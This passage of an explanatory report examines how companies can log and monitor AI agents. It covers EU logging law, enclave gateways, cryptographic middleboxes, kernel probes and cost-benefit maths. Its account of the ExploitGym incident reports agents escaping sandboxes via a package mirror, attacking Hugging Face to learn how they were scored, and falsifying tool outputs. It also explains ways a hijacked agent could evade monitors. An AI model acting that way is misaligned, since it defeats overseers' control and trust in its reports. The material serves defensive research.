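These duties were originally due to start applying in August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text of an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The official version on EUR-Lex sets these dates:

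| High-risk systems | Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under these duties only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

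Two technical standards should eventually explain how to log in practice, but neither was final in June, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The European standard is planned for publication on 30 May 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*), and the international one two weeks later (iTeh Standards, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*). Companies with systems in the Annex III group would then have about six months to adapt.

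By contrast, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. It also limits how long an organisation may keep that data. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, points out that logs of decisions about individuals are likely to be personal data, so both laws can apply to the same record.

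The two laws are easier to reconcile than they appear, because Article 12 requires a record of relevant events rather than a copy of everything the system processed. Courts and regulators have not yet tested this reading, but it fits the text. Flux Point Studios, another vendor, recommends logging only what the article's purposes require and replacing names with codes where possible. A company whose agent screens job applicants could log the time, the model version, the decision and a code for the applicant, without copying the whole CV into every trace.

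### Choosing what to keep

A company can keep a minimal record of every action in a trace for a long time and the full content only briefly. The table shows one way to do this for the database query. The periods are illustrative, and a company would have to check them against any legal duties it has.

| Part of the trace | What to store | For how long | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, agent, tool and outcome | Everything | One year | The team that runs the agent, and the security team |
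| Database query | The query, with customers' details replaced by codes | Six months | The team that runs the agent, and the security team |
| Rows returned | The number of rows, and a keyed hash for each customer | Six months | The security team |
| Full prompts, rows and replies | Everything except known secrets | 14 days | Named people, with a colleague's approval |
| Passwords and keys | Nothing | Not kept | Nobody |

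With these rules, an investigator who discovers a problem after three months can still see that the agent retrieved 40 customers' records at 10:02, and can work out which customers if they have the key to the codes. They cannot read the agent's prompt or the text that caused it to run the query. This loss matters when the cause was a prompt injection. A company can reduce it by keeping the full content for longer when a task looks suspicious, but it would still lose the most useful evidence of an attack that raised no suspicion within 14 days.

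Access rules need as much attention as retention periods. The LangSmith session flaw gave an attacker the victim's permissions, so the harm depended on how much each user could read. If all 200 engineers at a company can read every trace, an attacker who deceives one of them can read every trace too, whereas restricting engineers to their own team's traces limits the exposure from a stolen session to one team. The right to delete or change traces should belong to separate accounts that nobody uses for everyday debugging.

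The company should also record who reads the full content, and store that record outside the trace system so that an intruder cannot erase it. When the company deletes a trace, it also has to delete the copies outside the main store. Engineers often export traces as test cases or attach them to bug reports, and copies may remain in backups long after the original is deleted.

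## Ways to monitor agents with less to trust

A decrypting proxy can read, change and store everything that passes through it, although most oversight tasks need only some of these abilities. Engineers have tried to limit what monitors can do by running them in protected hardware, inspecting traffic without decrypting it, recording activity on the agent's own machine, and dividing a gateway's duties among separate programs. Each of these designs hides something from the overseer or shifts trust to another component, and some do both.

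### A gateway that its operator cannot read

An enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the administrator cannot read or change what runs there. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement that includes a hash of the code loaded into the enclave, called its measurement. A remote client can use the attestation to check which program is running before it sends any data.

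In June 2026, Xie and colleagues presented AEGIS, a model gateway that runs partly in an enclave. It is meant to stop a gateway's own operator from altering commands and stealing secrets, as some of the resellers in Liu and colleagues' study did. When the agent working on issue 412 sends its list of messages to the model through AEGIS, the steps are:

1. A small program on the developer's machine, the sidecar, connects to the enclave and sends a random number.
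2. The enclave returns an attestation containing its measurement, the random number and a hash of its certificate. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old attestation, and the hash ties the attestation to this particular connection.
3. The sidecar compares the measurement with the one it expects. If anything fails to match, it sends nothing.
4. Otherwise, the sidecar sends the messages over a TLS connection that ends inside the enclave. The host, which is the ordinary computer around the enclave, carries only ciphertext.
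5. The enclave passes the customer's gateway key to the host. The host checks the account, chooses a provider and returns the provider's key. It can name a provider but not an address, because the addresses are fixed in the enclave's code.
6. The enclave forwards the messages and returns the reply without changing either. It then reports token counts, status and response time to the host for billing.

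A client reads the published source code, builds the program and computes its hash to find out which measurement to expect. The operator must also enter each version in a public append-only log, so it cannot quietly give one customer a different program. Checking the code is feasible because the trusted path has only 851 lines. Xie and colleagues tested this by planting ten errors in a small sample of the code. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, with no false alarms on the clean version. But a skilled author could hide a backdoor much better than these errors were hidden, and the 851 lines do not include the toolkit, base image and compiler that AEGIS also relies on.

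The team tried four attacks on an ordinary gateway and on AEGIS. One altered a command, another swapped a package name, a third waited for a trigger before altering anything, and the fourth searched prompts for secrets. All four succeeded on the ordinary gateway and failed on AEGIS. The failures follow mostly from AEGIS's design, since an operator who has only ciphertext has no readable text to search or rewrite. The team's other tests are more informative about the implementation. In one, the researchers had the host specify an unknown provider, and the enclave refused the request.

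AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, while the model took about a second to answer. The same relay code took 3.7 milliseconds outside an enclave, so the enclave accounts for only 2 milliseconds of the delay. Agents often send larger requests because they resend the whole list of messages each time. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request, still short compared with the model's response time.

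AEGIS does not protect the providers' keys, which stay on the host, where an intruder could steal them as the malicious LiteLLM releases did. The host can also block traffic and see the size and timing of each piece of a reply. Xie and colleagues warn that an observer can reconstruct some of the text from these patterns, and that the operator is well placed to do so because it can collect practice data from its own accounts. Padding every piece to the same size would hide the sizes, but AEGIS does not do this yet.

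### Where inspection would have to go

AEGIS treats the gateway's operator as the attacker, but in a company the operator is usually the overseer. A company that adopted AEGIS would therefore hide its agents' traffic from its own security team. The team could still see which account made a request, when, and how many tokens it used. With that information, it could enforce a spending limit or notice an agent that suddenly makes ten times as many requests, but it could not find a command that uploads the customer database.

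To inspect the content, the company would have to put the inspection code inside the enclave, which would make the trusted program larger and harder to check. Xie and colleagues compared AEGIS with an open-source enclave gateway that also selects providers and handles payments. Counted the same way, AEGIS had 1,236 lines of code and the other gateway had 10,434. Adding a filter that parsed several providers' formats would probably make AEGIS larger too.

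Every change to the filter's code would change the measurement, so every client would have to accept a new one. The company could avoid this by loading the filter's rules as data, but the measurement would no longer show what the enclave does. Someone could add a rule that copies every prompt to an outside address, and the attestation would look the same.

The enclave would also have to encrypt each log entry before writing it to the host's disk, using a public key whose matching private key only the security team holds. Otherwise, an intruder on the host could still read the prompts in the logs.

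### Running the whole agent in protected hardware

The company can still monitor the agent if it puts the agent and its monitor inside the same protected environment. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Omega that uses a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the cloud company cannot read. The processor enforces three levels of privilege inside the machine. A trusted monitor has the highest, the software that manages the agents has the middle, and the agents and the model have the lowest. Before an agent calls a tool or contacts another agent, Omega checks the action against a written policy. It records the action and the decision in a tamper-evident log.

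The overseer can therefore block actions and keep a detailed log, while the cloud company cannot read the log or the agent's data. But Omega's trusted computing base (TCB) is much larger than AEGIS's. It includes the processor, the graphics chip that runs the model, and all the software that manages the agents.

Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine would be slow and wasteful. Bodea and colleagues measured a start-up time of about 18 seconds, and AMD's processors support only about 500 such machines per server. Omega instead runs many agents in one machine, and its developers report that it performs as well as an unprotected system. But a flaw in the shared software could expose all of those agents.

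An attestation identifies code but does not show that the code is safe. If hidden instructions in issue 412 hijack the agent, its attestation stays the same because its program and model have not changed. Only Omega's policy could stop the harmful action. Services outside the boundary, such as the code host, can also read the data they receive, whatever hardware the agent runs on.

An attacker may also be able to infer secrets from side channels, which are traces of a computation such as its timing or pattern of memory use. Researchers have broken several kinds of enclave this way, and AEGIS and Omega exclude such attacks from their security claims. Clients must still trust whoever makes the hardware. AEGIS runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon hosts the machine and signs the attestation, so AEGIS protects against the gateway's operator but not against Amazon.

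*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveyed this field and concluded that some of the hardware was mature enough for targeted uses, but that no established framework protected an agent from end to end. It cites a 2025 survey in which 75% of organisations said they were adopting confidential computing, but only 18% had it in production and the other adopters were still testing it.

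### Separate keys for parts of the traffic

Cryptography can limit what a proxy reads, and it doesn't require special hardware. An ordinary TLS connection has one set of keys, so a proxy that holds them can read and change everything. *Multi-Context TLS (mcTLS)* (Naylor, Schomp and colleagues, 2015) modifies the protocol so that different parts of the traffic have different keys. For web traffic, it suggests four parts: request headers, request body, response headers and response body.

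When curl connects to the code host with mcTLS, it first sends a message listing the middleboxes it wants to include and what each may read or write. Curl and the code host then each create half of every key, and each sends its halves to the middleboxes it approves. A middlebox needs both halves, so either side can deny it access.

The protocol separates read access from write access by attaching three authentication codes to each record. Curl and the code host can compute all three, a middlebox with write access can compute two, and a read-only middlebox can compute one. If a read-only middlebox changes the text, it cannot produce a valid writers' code, so the code host rejects the record. If a middlebox with write access changes the text, the code host accepts the record but can tell that the text is not curl's original.

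This would suit agents well. A program that adds access tokens could have permission to write request headers but no access to the bodies. A filter that looks for customer data could read request bodies without receiving the tokens. Neither program would have the full access of a decrypting proxy.

In tests, mcTLS had little effect on how fast web pages loaded once the researchers turned off a network setting that delays small messages. Servers could accept 23% to 35% fewer new connections per second than with an ordinary decrypting proxy, because they had to create and send the extra keys. The client can take over that work, but the server can then no longer refuse a middlebox. Naylor and colleagues acknowledge that each party added to a connection enlarges the attack surface, since a bug in any party could compromise the connection.

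### Searching encrypted text

A middlebox that only searches for certain words may not need to decrypt the traffic. Sherry, Lan and colleagues (2015) built *BlindBox*, a system that compares encrypted keywords with encrypted text.

The client and server first agree on an extra secret key as part of their TLS connection. The middlebox uses a cryptographic exchange to get its keywords encrypted with that key, without learning the key or revealing the keywords. The client then sends its message twice, once as normal TLS traffic and once as a series of short, separately encrypted fragments. If a fragment matches an encrypted keyword, the middlebox learns which keyword appeared and where, but almost nothing about the rest of the message. The server checks that the fragments came from the message, because a dishonest client could otherwise send harmless fragments with a harmful message.

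Many filters need more than exact matches, so BlindBox has a second mode in which a match lets the middlebox decrypt the whole connection. An overseer could use this mode to read an agent's request only if it contained, say, the marker the company puts in confidential documents.

The middlebox could search 186 megabits per second on one processor core, faster than common inspection software at the time. But setting up a connection took up to a minute and a half with thousands of keywords, compared with less than a second with tens, because the middlebox needs every keyword encrypted afresh for each connection. *Patterns and Interactions in Network Security* (2019) identifies this preparation as BlindBox's largest overhead. An agent that runs curl 40 times may open 40 connections, so with a large set of rules, setup could take an hour.

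BlindBox also requires at least one end of the connection to be honest. If a hijacked agent sends data to an attacker's server, neither end is honest, and the two can agree to encrypt the data before BlindBox splits it into fragments. A decrypting proxy's keyword filter would miss that data too, although the proxy could block any message it could not interpret.

### Proving that a hidden request follows the rules

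A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes*, by Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, applies this to network rules. Suppose an agent may send requests only to its company's own projects on the code host. The agent's machine downloads this rule from the middlebox that enforces it, connects to the code host as usual and encrypts its request. It then computes a proof that the encrypted request names a permitted project. The middlebox checks the proof and forwards the request, or blocks it if the proof is missing or false. The middlebox never receives the unencrypted request or access token, and the code host needs no new software.

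The difficult part is stopping the client from proving something about a harmless text while sending a different one. TLS 1.3 does not prevent this, because one ciphertext could decrypt to different texts under different keys, so the proof must also show that the key came from this connection's handshake. The overseer then does not have to trust the agent's machine to apply the rule honestly, but a client can still hide forbidden content by encrypting it before putting it in the request.

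In the first version, the client took about 14 seconds to compute the proof for a new connection and 3 to 8 seconds for each later message. The middlebox needed only 2 to 5 milliseconds to check a proof. Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues, in *Zombie*, reduced the client's delay by doing most of the work in advance. The cipher they used combines a message M with a pseudorandom pad P to produce the ciphertext C:

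C = M ⊕ P

Here ⊕ flips each bit of the message where the pad has a 1. The pad does not depend on the message, so the client can compute the pad and prove it correct while idle. Doing this in advance cut the delay to less than 300 milliseconds for a filter that blocks certain domain names.

Zombie can also let messages through and check their proofs afterwards, which removes the delay. This is a poor way to prevent data theft, because the data has already left by the time a check fails.

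Even the faster system is too slow for most of an agent's traffic. One middlebox could check about 380 packets of 255 bytes each second, or roughly 97 kilobytes per second. Searching for patterns, such as the format of a credit card number, took 1 to 2 milliseconds per byte. At that rate, checking a 200-kilobyte prompt would take between three and seven minutes. The overseer also gets no record to investigate later, because the check reveals only whether each message complied.

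### Why few networks use these protocols

mcTLS and BlindBox are hard to deploy mainly because they require new software on the server as well as the client. Zhang and colleagues note that TLS 1.3 took ten years to design, and that only 60% of HTTPS servers supported it five years after it became a standard. Server operators would probably be slower to adopt a protocol that mainly benefits the administrators of other networks.

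Naylor et al. (2017) designed a successor to mcTLS that works with existing TLS clients and servers, and *PrivBox* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) is one of a series of attempts to improve on BlindBox. Companies, however, have mostly chosen cheaper methods, such as installing a private root certificate or sharing keys. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot compared many schemes on 27 criteria and found that general-purpose protocols for middleboxes did not serve any use well.

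An agent's overseer has one advantage over the administrators of the 2010s because it controls the client software. A company could add a new protocol to all of its agents in a day, but it could not make every website support the protocol. Starting with the connection to the model is more realistic, since only a few providers would have to cooperate.

### Reading plaintext on the agent's own machine

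A program holds a message as readable text before encrypting it, so a monitor on the same machine can copy the text then. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that does this with eBPF programs in the Linux kernel. It attaches probes to two functions in the encryption library, one that receives text to encrypt and one that returns decrypted text. When curl passes its request to the library, the probe copies it. Curl still connects directly to the code host and checks the real certificate, so the overseer needs no private CA, and a proxy's faulty checks cannot weaken the connection.

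Other probes record when the agent or its subprocesses start programs, open files or make connections. AgentSight links these events to the model's replies by checking whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and whether the reply contains the same file name, address or command. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page made an agent send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37, and passed them to a second model, which identified the attack.

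AgentSight added little overhead, slowing three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%, although the researchers ran each task only three times. However, its design can miss delayed actions. If an agent schedules a job to run an hour later, the operating system starts the job, so the job does not descend from the agent's process.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each new prompt a label and attaches it to every process, file and network connection that the resulting actions affect. If another program opens a labelled file the next day, it receives the label too, so an investigator can trace its actions back to the original prompt. The tool slowed tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. It worked in two case studies, but Bao and colleagues have not measured how often it attaches a label wrongly or fails to attach one where it should.

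### The privileges that kernel probes need

These tools need administrator or near-administrator rights, and their probes can copy text from other programs that use the same encryption library. AgentSight limits its records to the agent and its subprocesses, but an attacker who took over the tool could remove that limit. Linux checks that an eBPF program will finish and will not corrupt memory, but not whether the program that receives the copied text keeps it secret. In AgentSight, that program and its probes add about 6,000 lines of code to the TCB for the confidentiality of the agent's traffic.

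If the second model runs at an outside company, prompts and access tokens go there as well. The model also reads text that an attacker may have written, and the attacker could include text meant to make it report that nothing is wrong.

Zheng and colleagues call the boundaries they monitor "tamper-proof", which is too strong. An agent that gained administrator rights could remove the probes. An agent could also run a program with its own encryption code, which the probes would not cover. The kernel would record the program and its connection, but not what it sent. Stronger isolation can also make monitoring harder. Docker's sandboxes are virtual machines with their own kernels, so probes on the host cannot read the encryption library inside them. The monitor would have to run in the same virtual machine as the agent, where a hijacked agent has a better chance of reaching it.

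A monitor can enforce some useful rules without access to plaintext. In ClawLess, Lu and colleagues' framework for enforcing rules beneath the agent, an overseer can write a rule that blocks all outgoing connections once the agent has read a sensitive file. The monitor then never has to judge whether a particular upload contains the file's contents. The rule would be too strict for an agent that has to send its work somewhere afterwards, including to a model on the internet.

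### Tracing inside the agent program

Tracing code that runs inside the agent program needs far less privilege than kernel probes. It has the same permissions as the agent program, so an attacker who takes it over gains little more than they would by taking over the agent program itself.

The weakness of this kind of tracing is that it records only what the agent program handles. Suppose the agent runs a project's tests with one shell command, and a test script downloads a file and uploads some passwords. The trace contains the command and whatever the script printed, but not the download or the upload, because the script ran in a separate process. Zheng and colleagues point out that a single shell command can escape this kind of tracing.

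A company can combine the two methods without giving a privileged program access to plaintext. The tracing code records prompts and tool calls, and a kernel sensor records only processes, files and connections. In the example, the sensor would list two connections that nothing in the trace explains. An investigator would know which script to examine, though not what it uploaded. The sensor would still need high privileges, but its records would not contain prompts or access tokens.

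### Dividing a gateway's duties

A typical gateway holds keys, records traffic and blocks actions, so an intruder who breaks into it gains all three powers. A company can instead split these jobs among separate programs, which requires no special hardware or new protocol.

| Program | What it receives | What an intruder could do | What an intruder could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key holder | Credentials, and requests to use them | Steal or misuse the keys | Read old traces or approve commands |
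| Recorder | Encrypted copies of events | Delete entries or refuse new ones | Read the entries or use the keys |
| Blocker | Each command the model proposes | Approve harmful commands or stop all work | Write new commands or use the keys |

The recorder does not need to read what it stores. The agent program can encrypt each event with the security team's public key before sending it, and a hash chain can reveal deleted entries. Encryption slows investigations, because nobody can search the store without first decrypting it.

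The key holder is harder to restrict because it has to decrypt an HTTPS request to add an access token, which lets it read the body too. The key holder could instead use its long-lived key to obtain a token that covers one project and expires within an hour, and give that token to the agent. No program would then have to decrypt the agent's requests, but a hijacked agent could send the token to an attacker, who could use it until it expired. Some services accept a signature instead of a token. For these services, the key holder can sign a hash of the request without reading the request, but then it cannot check what it is authorising.

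If model providers signed their replies, companies could also stop trusting gateways to pass on commands unchanged. Gateways would remain in the TCB for confidentiality, however, because they would still read every prompt. Some agents act on the first part of a reply before the rest arrives. They would have to wait for the provider to finish and sign the whole reply, or the provider would have to sign each part. AEGIS avoids this problem because its encrypted connection protects each part as it arrives, and it does not need the provider's help.

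Separate programs protect a company only if an attacker has to break into each one. If they run in the same cloud account, one stolen administrator password may give an attacker access to all of them. LiteLLM's two-engineer approval rule failed in a similar way once an attacker held both engineers' tokens.

### The designs compared

The table compares these designs with an ordinary decrypting proxy. The third column lists what else, besides the agent program and the server, must work correctly to keep the agent's traffic confidential.

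| Design | What the overseer can see | What must work correctly | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decrypting proxy | All decrypted traffic | The proxy, its CA key and its administrators | A private CA on every client |
| Enclave: AEGIS | Accounts, timing and token counts | The hardware, the enclave's code and the sidecar | About 6 ms for a small request, and no inspection of content |
| Enclave: Omega | Agents' actions and policy decisions | The hardware and all the software that manages agents | Special processors and graphics chips |
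| Cryptography: mcTLS | The parts of the traffic that both ends allow | Each middlebox, for the parts it can read | New server software, and 23–35% fewer new connections per second |
| Cryptography: BlindBox | Keyword matches, or a whole connection after a match | The cryptography, and whoever writes the keywords | New server software, and up to 1.5 minutes to connect |
| Cryptography: zero-knowledge proofs | Whether each message follows the rule | The proof software | From under 300 ms to several seconds per message |
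| Agent's machine: kernel probes | Processes, files, connections and most plaintext | The kernel and a highly privileged monitor | Tasks take up to 8% longer |
| Agent's machine: tracing code | Prompts, replies and tool calls | The tracing code and the trace store | No record of what subprocesses do |
| Separate duties, with signed replies | Commands and recorded events | The key holder if it decrypts requests, and any gateway that passes on prompts | More programs to run, and providers have to sign |

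## When the visibility is worth the added risk

Every design for monitoring agents gives attackers something to break into, so a company must judge whether monitoring prevents more harm than it makes possible. Researchers who want more monitoring have mostly pointed to what agents could do unobserved, while opponents of built-in access have pointed to what happened to earlier surveillance systems. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gave both sides new evidence.

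### The case for watching agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines visibility as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. The paper's main concern is that an agent can take many consequential steps before a person notices. Some harm also becomes visible only across many cases. An agent that screens, interviews and selects job applicants might favour one group for years without any single decision looking wrong. People who delegate work to other people use performance reviews and audits to catch such problems. Agents may even be easier to supervise in one respect, because developers can build them to record their own work in detail, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out.

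The 2024 paper proposes identifiers that tell others they are dealing with an agent, real-time monitoring that flags or blocks actions as they happen, and activity logs for later investigation. Real-time monitoring does not require logs, because a monitor can check each action against a rule and then discard the record. An attacker who broke into such a monitor would find little history to steal. But the monitor catches only what someone has thought to look for, such as a forbidden tool or an exceeded spending limit. Investigators need logs to find the problems it misses, and harms that develop slowly may require keeping those logs long after the agent has stopped running.

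Chan and colleagues want the amount of detail to rise with the risk of the agent's work, and each reader to get only as much as the job requires. They also warn that when an agent acts for a person, information about the agent may amount to information about the person. The company that runs the agent can already see the agent's inputs and outputs, so it or a government could watch people through their agents more easily than directly.

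*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an "oversight layer", which detects when an agent needs correcting and gives someone a way to step in. A company benefits from an oversight layer even if no other company has one, whereas identifiers only work if other organisations recognise them. The paper also describes how such systems could fail. People ignore warnings that come too often. Leaked records of agents' activity would show attackers which agents were worth attacking and which websites they visited, and so where to plant hidden instructions. Identifiers that rely on certificate authorities would inherit those authorities' weaknesses.

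The Frontier Model Forum recommends audit logs where appropriate and human approval for high-stakes actions, but cautions that approvals may create only an illusion of oversight if users click through them. It lists monitoring that preserves users' privacy as an open problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature than other infrastructure for agents.

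These publications explain what monitoring could do, but offer little evidence of how much harm it prevents. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that monitoring systems in use at AI companies had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

### What the records of the Hugging Face attack revealed

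From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a known flaw in a program. OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox and intended to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other. The agents could install software only through Artifactory, an internal mirror of public package registries. Agents found flaws in the mirror, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

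Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the mirror as a message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' chains of thought, the text in which they reason before acting.

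| Finding | Record that it mainly came from |
|---|---|
| Agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files | The message board |
| How the agents moved through Hugging Face's servers | Timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Most agents joined the attack to learn how the test was scored | Transcripts |
| Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task | Transcripts |
| Three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none did | Transcripts |
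| At least 96 transcripts contained falsified tool calls | Transcripts |

The finding about the agents' motives would have been hard to reach any other way. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the secret codes that proved they had completed their tasks. They did not simply submit the codes, because they believed a second model would read their transcripts and disqualify cheaters. OpenAI had set up no such check. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, METR's analysis tagged 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents mainly as looking for solutions. The difference affects the fix, because hiding the solutions better would not have stopped an agent that wanted to see how the scorer worked.

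The transcripts also show why a record of commands may not be enough. One agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The agent had tampered with the system that carried out its commands, and its chain of thought discussed the successful test. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries of this kind. All those METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler tampering.

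METR estimates that even these records covered only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, partly because some sandboxes had reset and lost recent history. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its account was misleading. The analysis used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and few companies could spend that much on one investigation.

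The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. The July records are good evidence for doing this, though they do not show that keeping records prevents attacks.

### Why the records did not stop the attack

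Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know during the attack that its agents were responsible, although it had received warnings. On 27 June a security tool reported that something was scanning for open ports inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an earlier ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the people on call advised that the run did not have to stop.

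On 4 July heavy traffic from agents made the mirror unavailable. Staff found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They rebuilt the mirror and allowed the tests to resume on 7 July. Agents reached the internet through the new mirror the next day and compromised Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, after an alert about unusual requests involving account permissions.

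The port scans, outages and strange permission requests were all visible in metadata, which is information about activity rather than its content, so no one had to read a prompt or decrypt a connection to notice these warnings. But the metadata did not show the agents' goals, which may be why the first warning seemed less urgent than it was.

OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but OpenAI is judging in hindsight a system that it expanded because of this attack. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

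The incident is also evidence that security controls can add risk. OpenAI had installed the mirror partly to reduce agents' direct contact with the outside world. Because many agents shared one mirror, they could find each other there, and because the mirror could fetch files from outside, a flaw in it let them reach the outside world. Removing the shared password after the first compromise did not stop the agents, who found other flaws. OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several independent controls, and that companies should expect attacks on the controls themselves.

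### The case against built-in access

The best-known argument against giving an overseer extra access concerns governments rather than employers. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Abelson, Anderson and 13 other computer scientists and security experts, responded to American and British proposals to guarantee police access to encrypted data.

They made three main objections to guaranteed access. First, it would reverse good practice. Modern systems delete encryption keys after use so that a later theft cannot expose old messages, but an authority that wants to read old messages needs someone to keep the keys. Second, it would make systems more complex, and each new feature can interact badly with existing ones. Testing would be especially difficult because police would normally use the access in secret. Third, attackers would have a strong reason to target whoever held the keys, since one break-in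 could expose everyone's data.

All three objections apply to some agent monitors. Storing session keys in a recorder removes the protection that deleting them provides. The HTTPS studies found that inspection products added their own flaws. The malicious LiteLLM releases searched for the keys that gateways hold for whole companies.

Intruders have also turned real wiretapping systems against the people they were supposed to serve. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly listened to more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including the prime minister's. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) describes how they did it. Vodafone's telephone switches, made by Ericsson, contained software for lawful wiretaps. Vodafone had received this software in an upgrade but had not bought the companion program that keeps track of authorised taps, which police wiretaps would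 have needed. The intruders installed hidden code that switched on the wiretapping functions and sent copies of calls to prepaid phones. Without the companion program, Vodafone had no list of authorised taps to compare with the active ones.

The intruders were discovered only because an update to their code interfered with text messages. Missing records then hampered the investigation. Vodafone lost access logs when it upgraded some servers, and it destroyed visitors' sign-in books after the usual retention period. The Greek case is therefore an argument for keeping logs as well as against dormant access.

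In the second case, which US officials disclosed in 2024, a China-linked group known as Salt Typhoon broke into several American telecommunications companies. A 1994 law requires US carriers to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said that the intruders had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that police had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use that information to learn which of its people the US was watching. The agencies did not say that the intruders had used the wiretapping systems to listen to calls, so this case is weaker evidence than the Greek one that an attacker can take over the monitor itself.

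Neither case shows how often wiretapping systems are compromised. Many carriers have operated them for decades without any known compromise, but some compromises may have gone undetected.

### How an employer's monitor differs from a wiretap

A company's gateway resembles a wiretapping system in the ways that matter most to an attacker. Both give access to many conversations from a single point, the access is always available, and its misuse can look like normal use. Like the Greek intruders, who relied on a function that already existed, someone who takes over a gateway needs only the functions the company installed it to perform.

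Police, however, need potential access to almost all of the carriers' customers, because they don't know in advance whom they will investigate. An employer chooses which agents to run and what each can access, so it can keep its most valuable secrets away from the monitor. It can also remove the monitor in a day, whereas a legal requirement for police access affects every carrier and may last for decades.

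Agent monitoring also differs from a wiretap, which has to work without the target's knowledge or help. An employer controls the agent program, so the program can copy its own prompts, encrypt them for the security team and send them to a recorder without anything intercepting the connection. The employer can also test this arrangement openly. The second objection in *Keys Under Doormats* is therefore much weaker here, although an agent that works against its overseer may stop cooperating.

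The benefits and risks also fall on different people. Guaranteed police access benefits investigators but puts every user at risk. An employer benefits from its own monitor and bears much of the damage if the monitor fails, but a customer whose record passes through an agent did not choose the monitor and gains little from it. Employer monitoring resembles police access even more when one commercial gateway serves thousands of companies, because that gateway is as concentrated a target as a telephone network.

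### A comparison of expected losses

One way to weigh these considerations is to compare the harm a monitor prevents in an average year with the loss it causes. Monitoring is worthwhile when

N × a × d × H > m × C

Here N is the number of agents, a is the chance that a given agent causes a serious incident in a year, d is the share of that harm the monitor prevents, and H is the loss from an incident. The chance that an attacker compromises the monitor in a year is m, and C is the resulting loss.

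Suppose a company has 200 agents, each with a 2% chance a year of causing a $50,000 incident, and a decrypting gateway that prevents 60% of the harm. (These figures are invented.) The company would expect four incidents a year without the gateway, so the gateway's expected benefit is 4 × 60% × $50,000 = $120,000 a year. If the gateway has a 3% chance a year of being compromised and holds credentials whose theft could cost the company $5 million, the expected loss from a compromise is $150,000 a year, which is more than the benefit.

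Now suppose the company replaces those credentials with ones that each cover a single project and expire quickly. The gateway is no harder to break into, but if this change reduces the possible loss to $1 million, the expected loss falls to $30,000 and the gateway is clearly worthwhile.

Adding agents may not justify the gateway, because each new agent usually brings its own credentials and data, which increase C. Each agent adds $600 to the benefit, so the gateway would break even at 250 agents if C stayed at $5 million. But if C grows by $25,000 per agent (the original $5 million divided by 200), the expected loss is $750 per agent. This exceeds the $600 benefit, so the gateway costs more than it saves for any number of agents.

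The company could also divide the gateway into ten cells, each serving 20 agents and holding $500,000 worth of secrets. If each cell has the same 3% chance of compromise, the expected loss is 10 × 3% × $500,000, or $150,000 as before. As with separate certificate authorities, a total loss becomes much rarer, provided that no flaw in shared software exposes every cell. This matters to a company that could survive a $500,000 loss but not a $5 million one.

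### How far to trust the numbers

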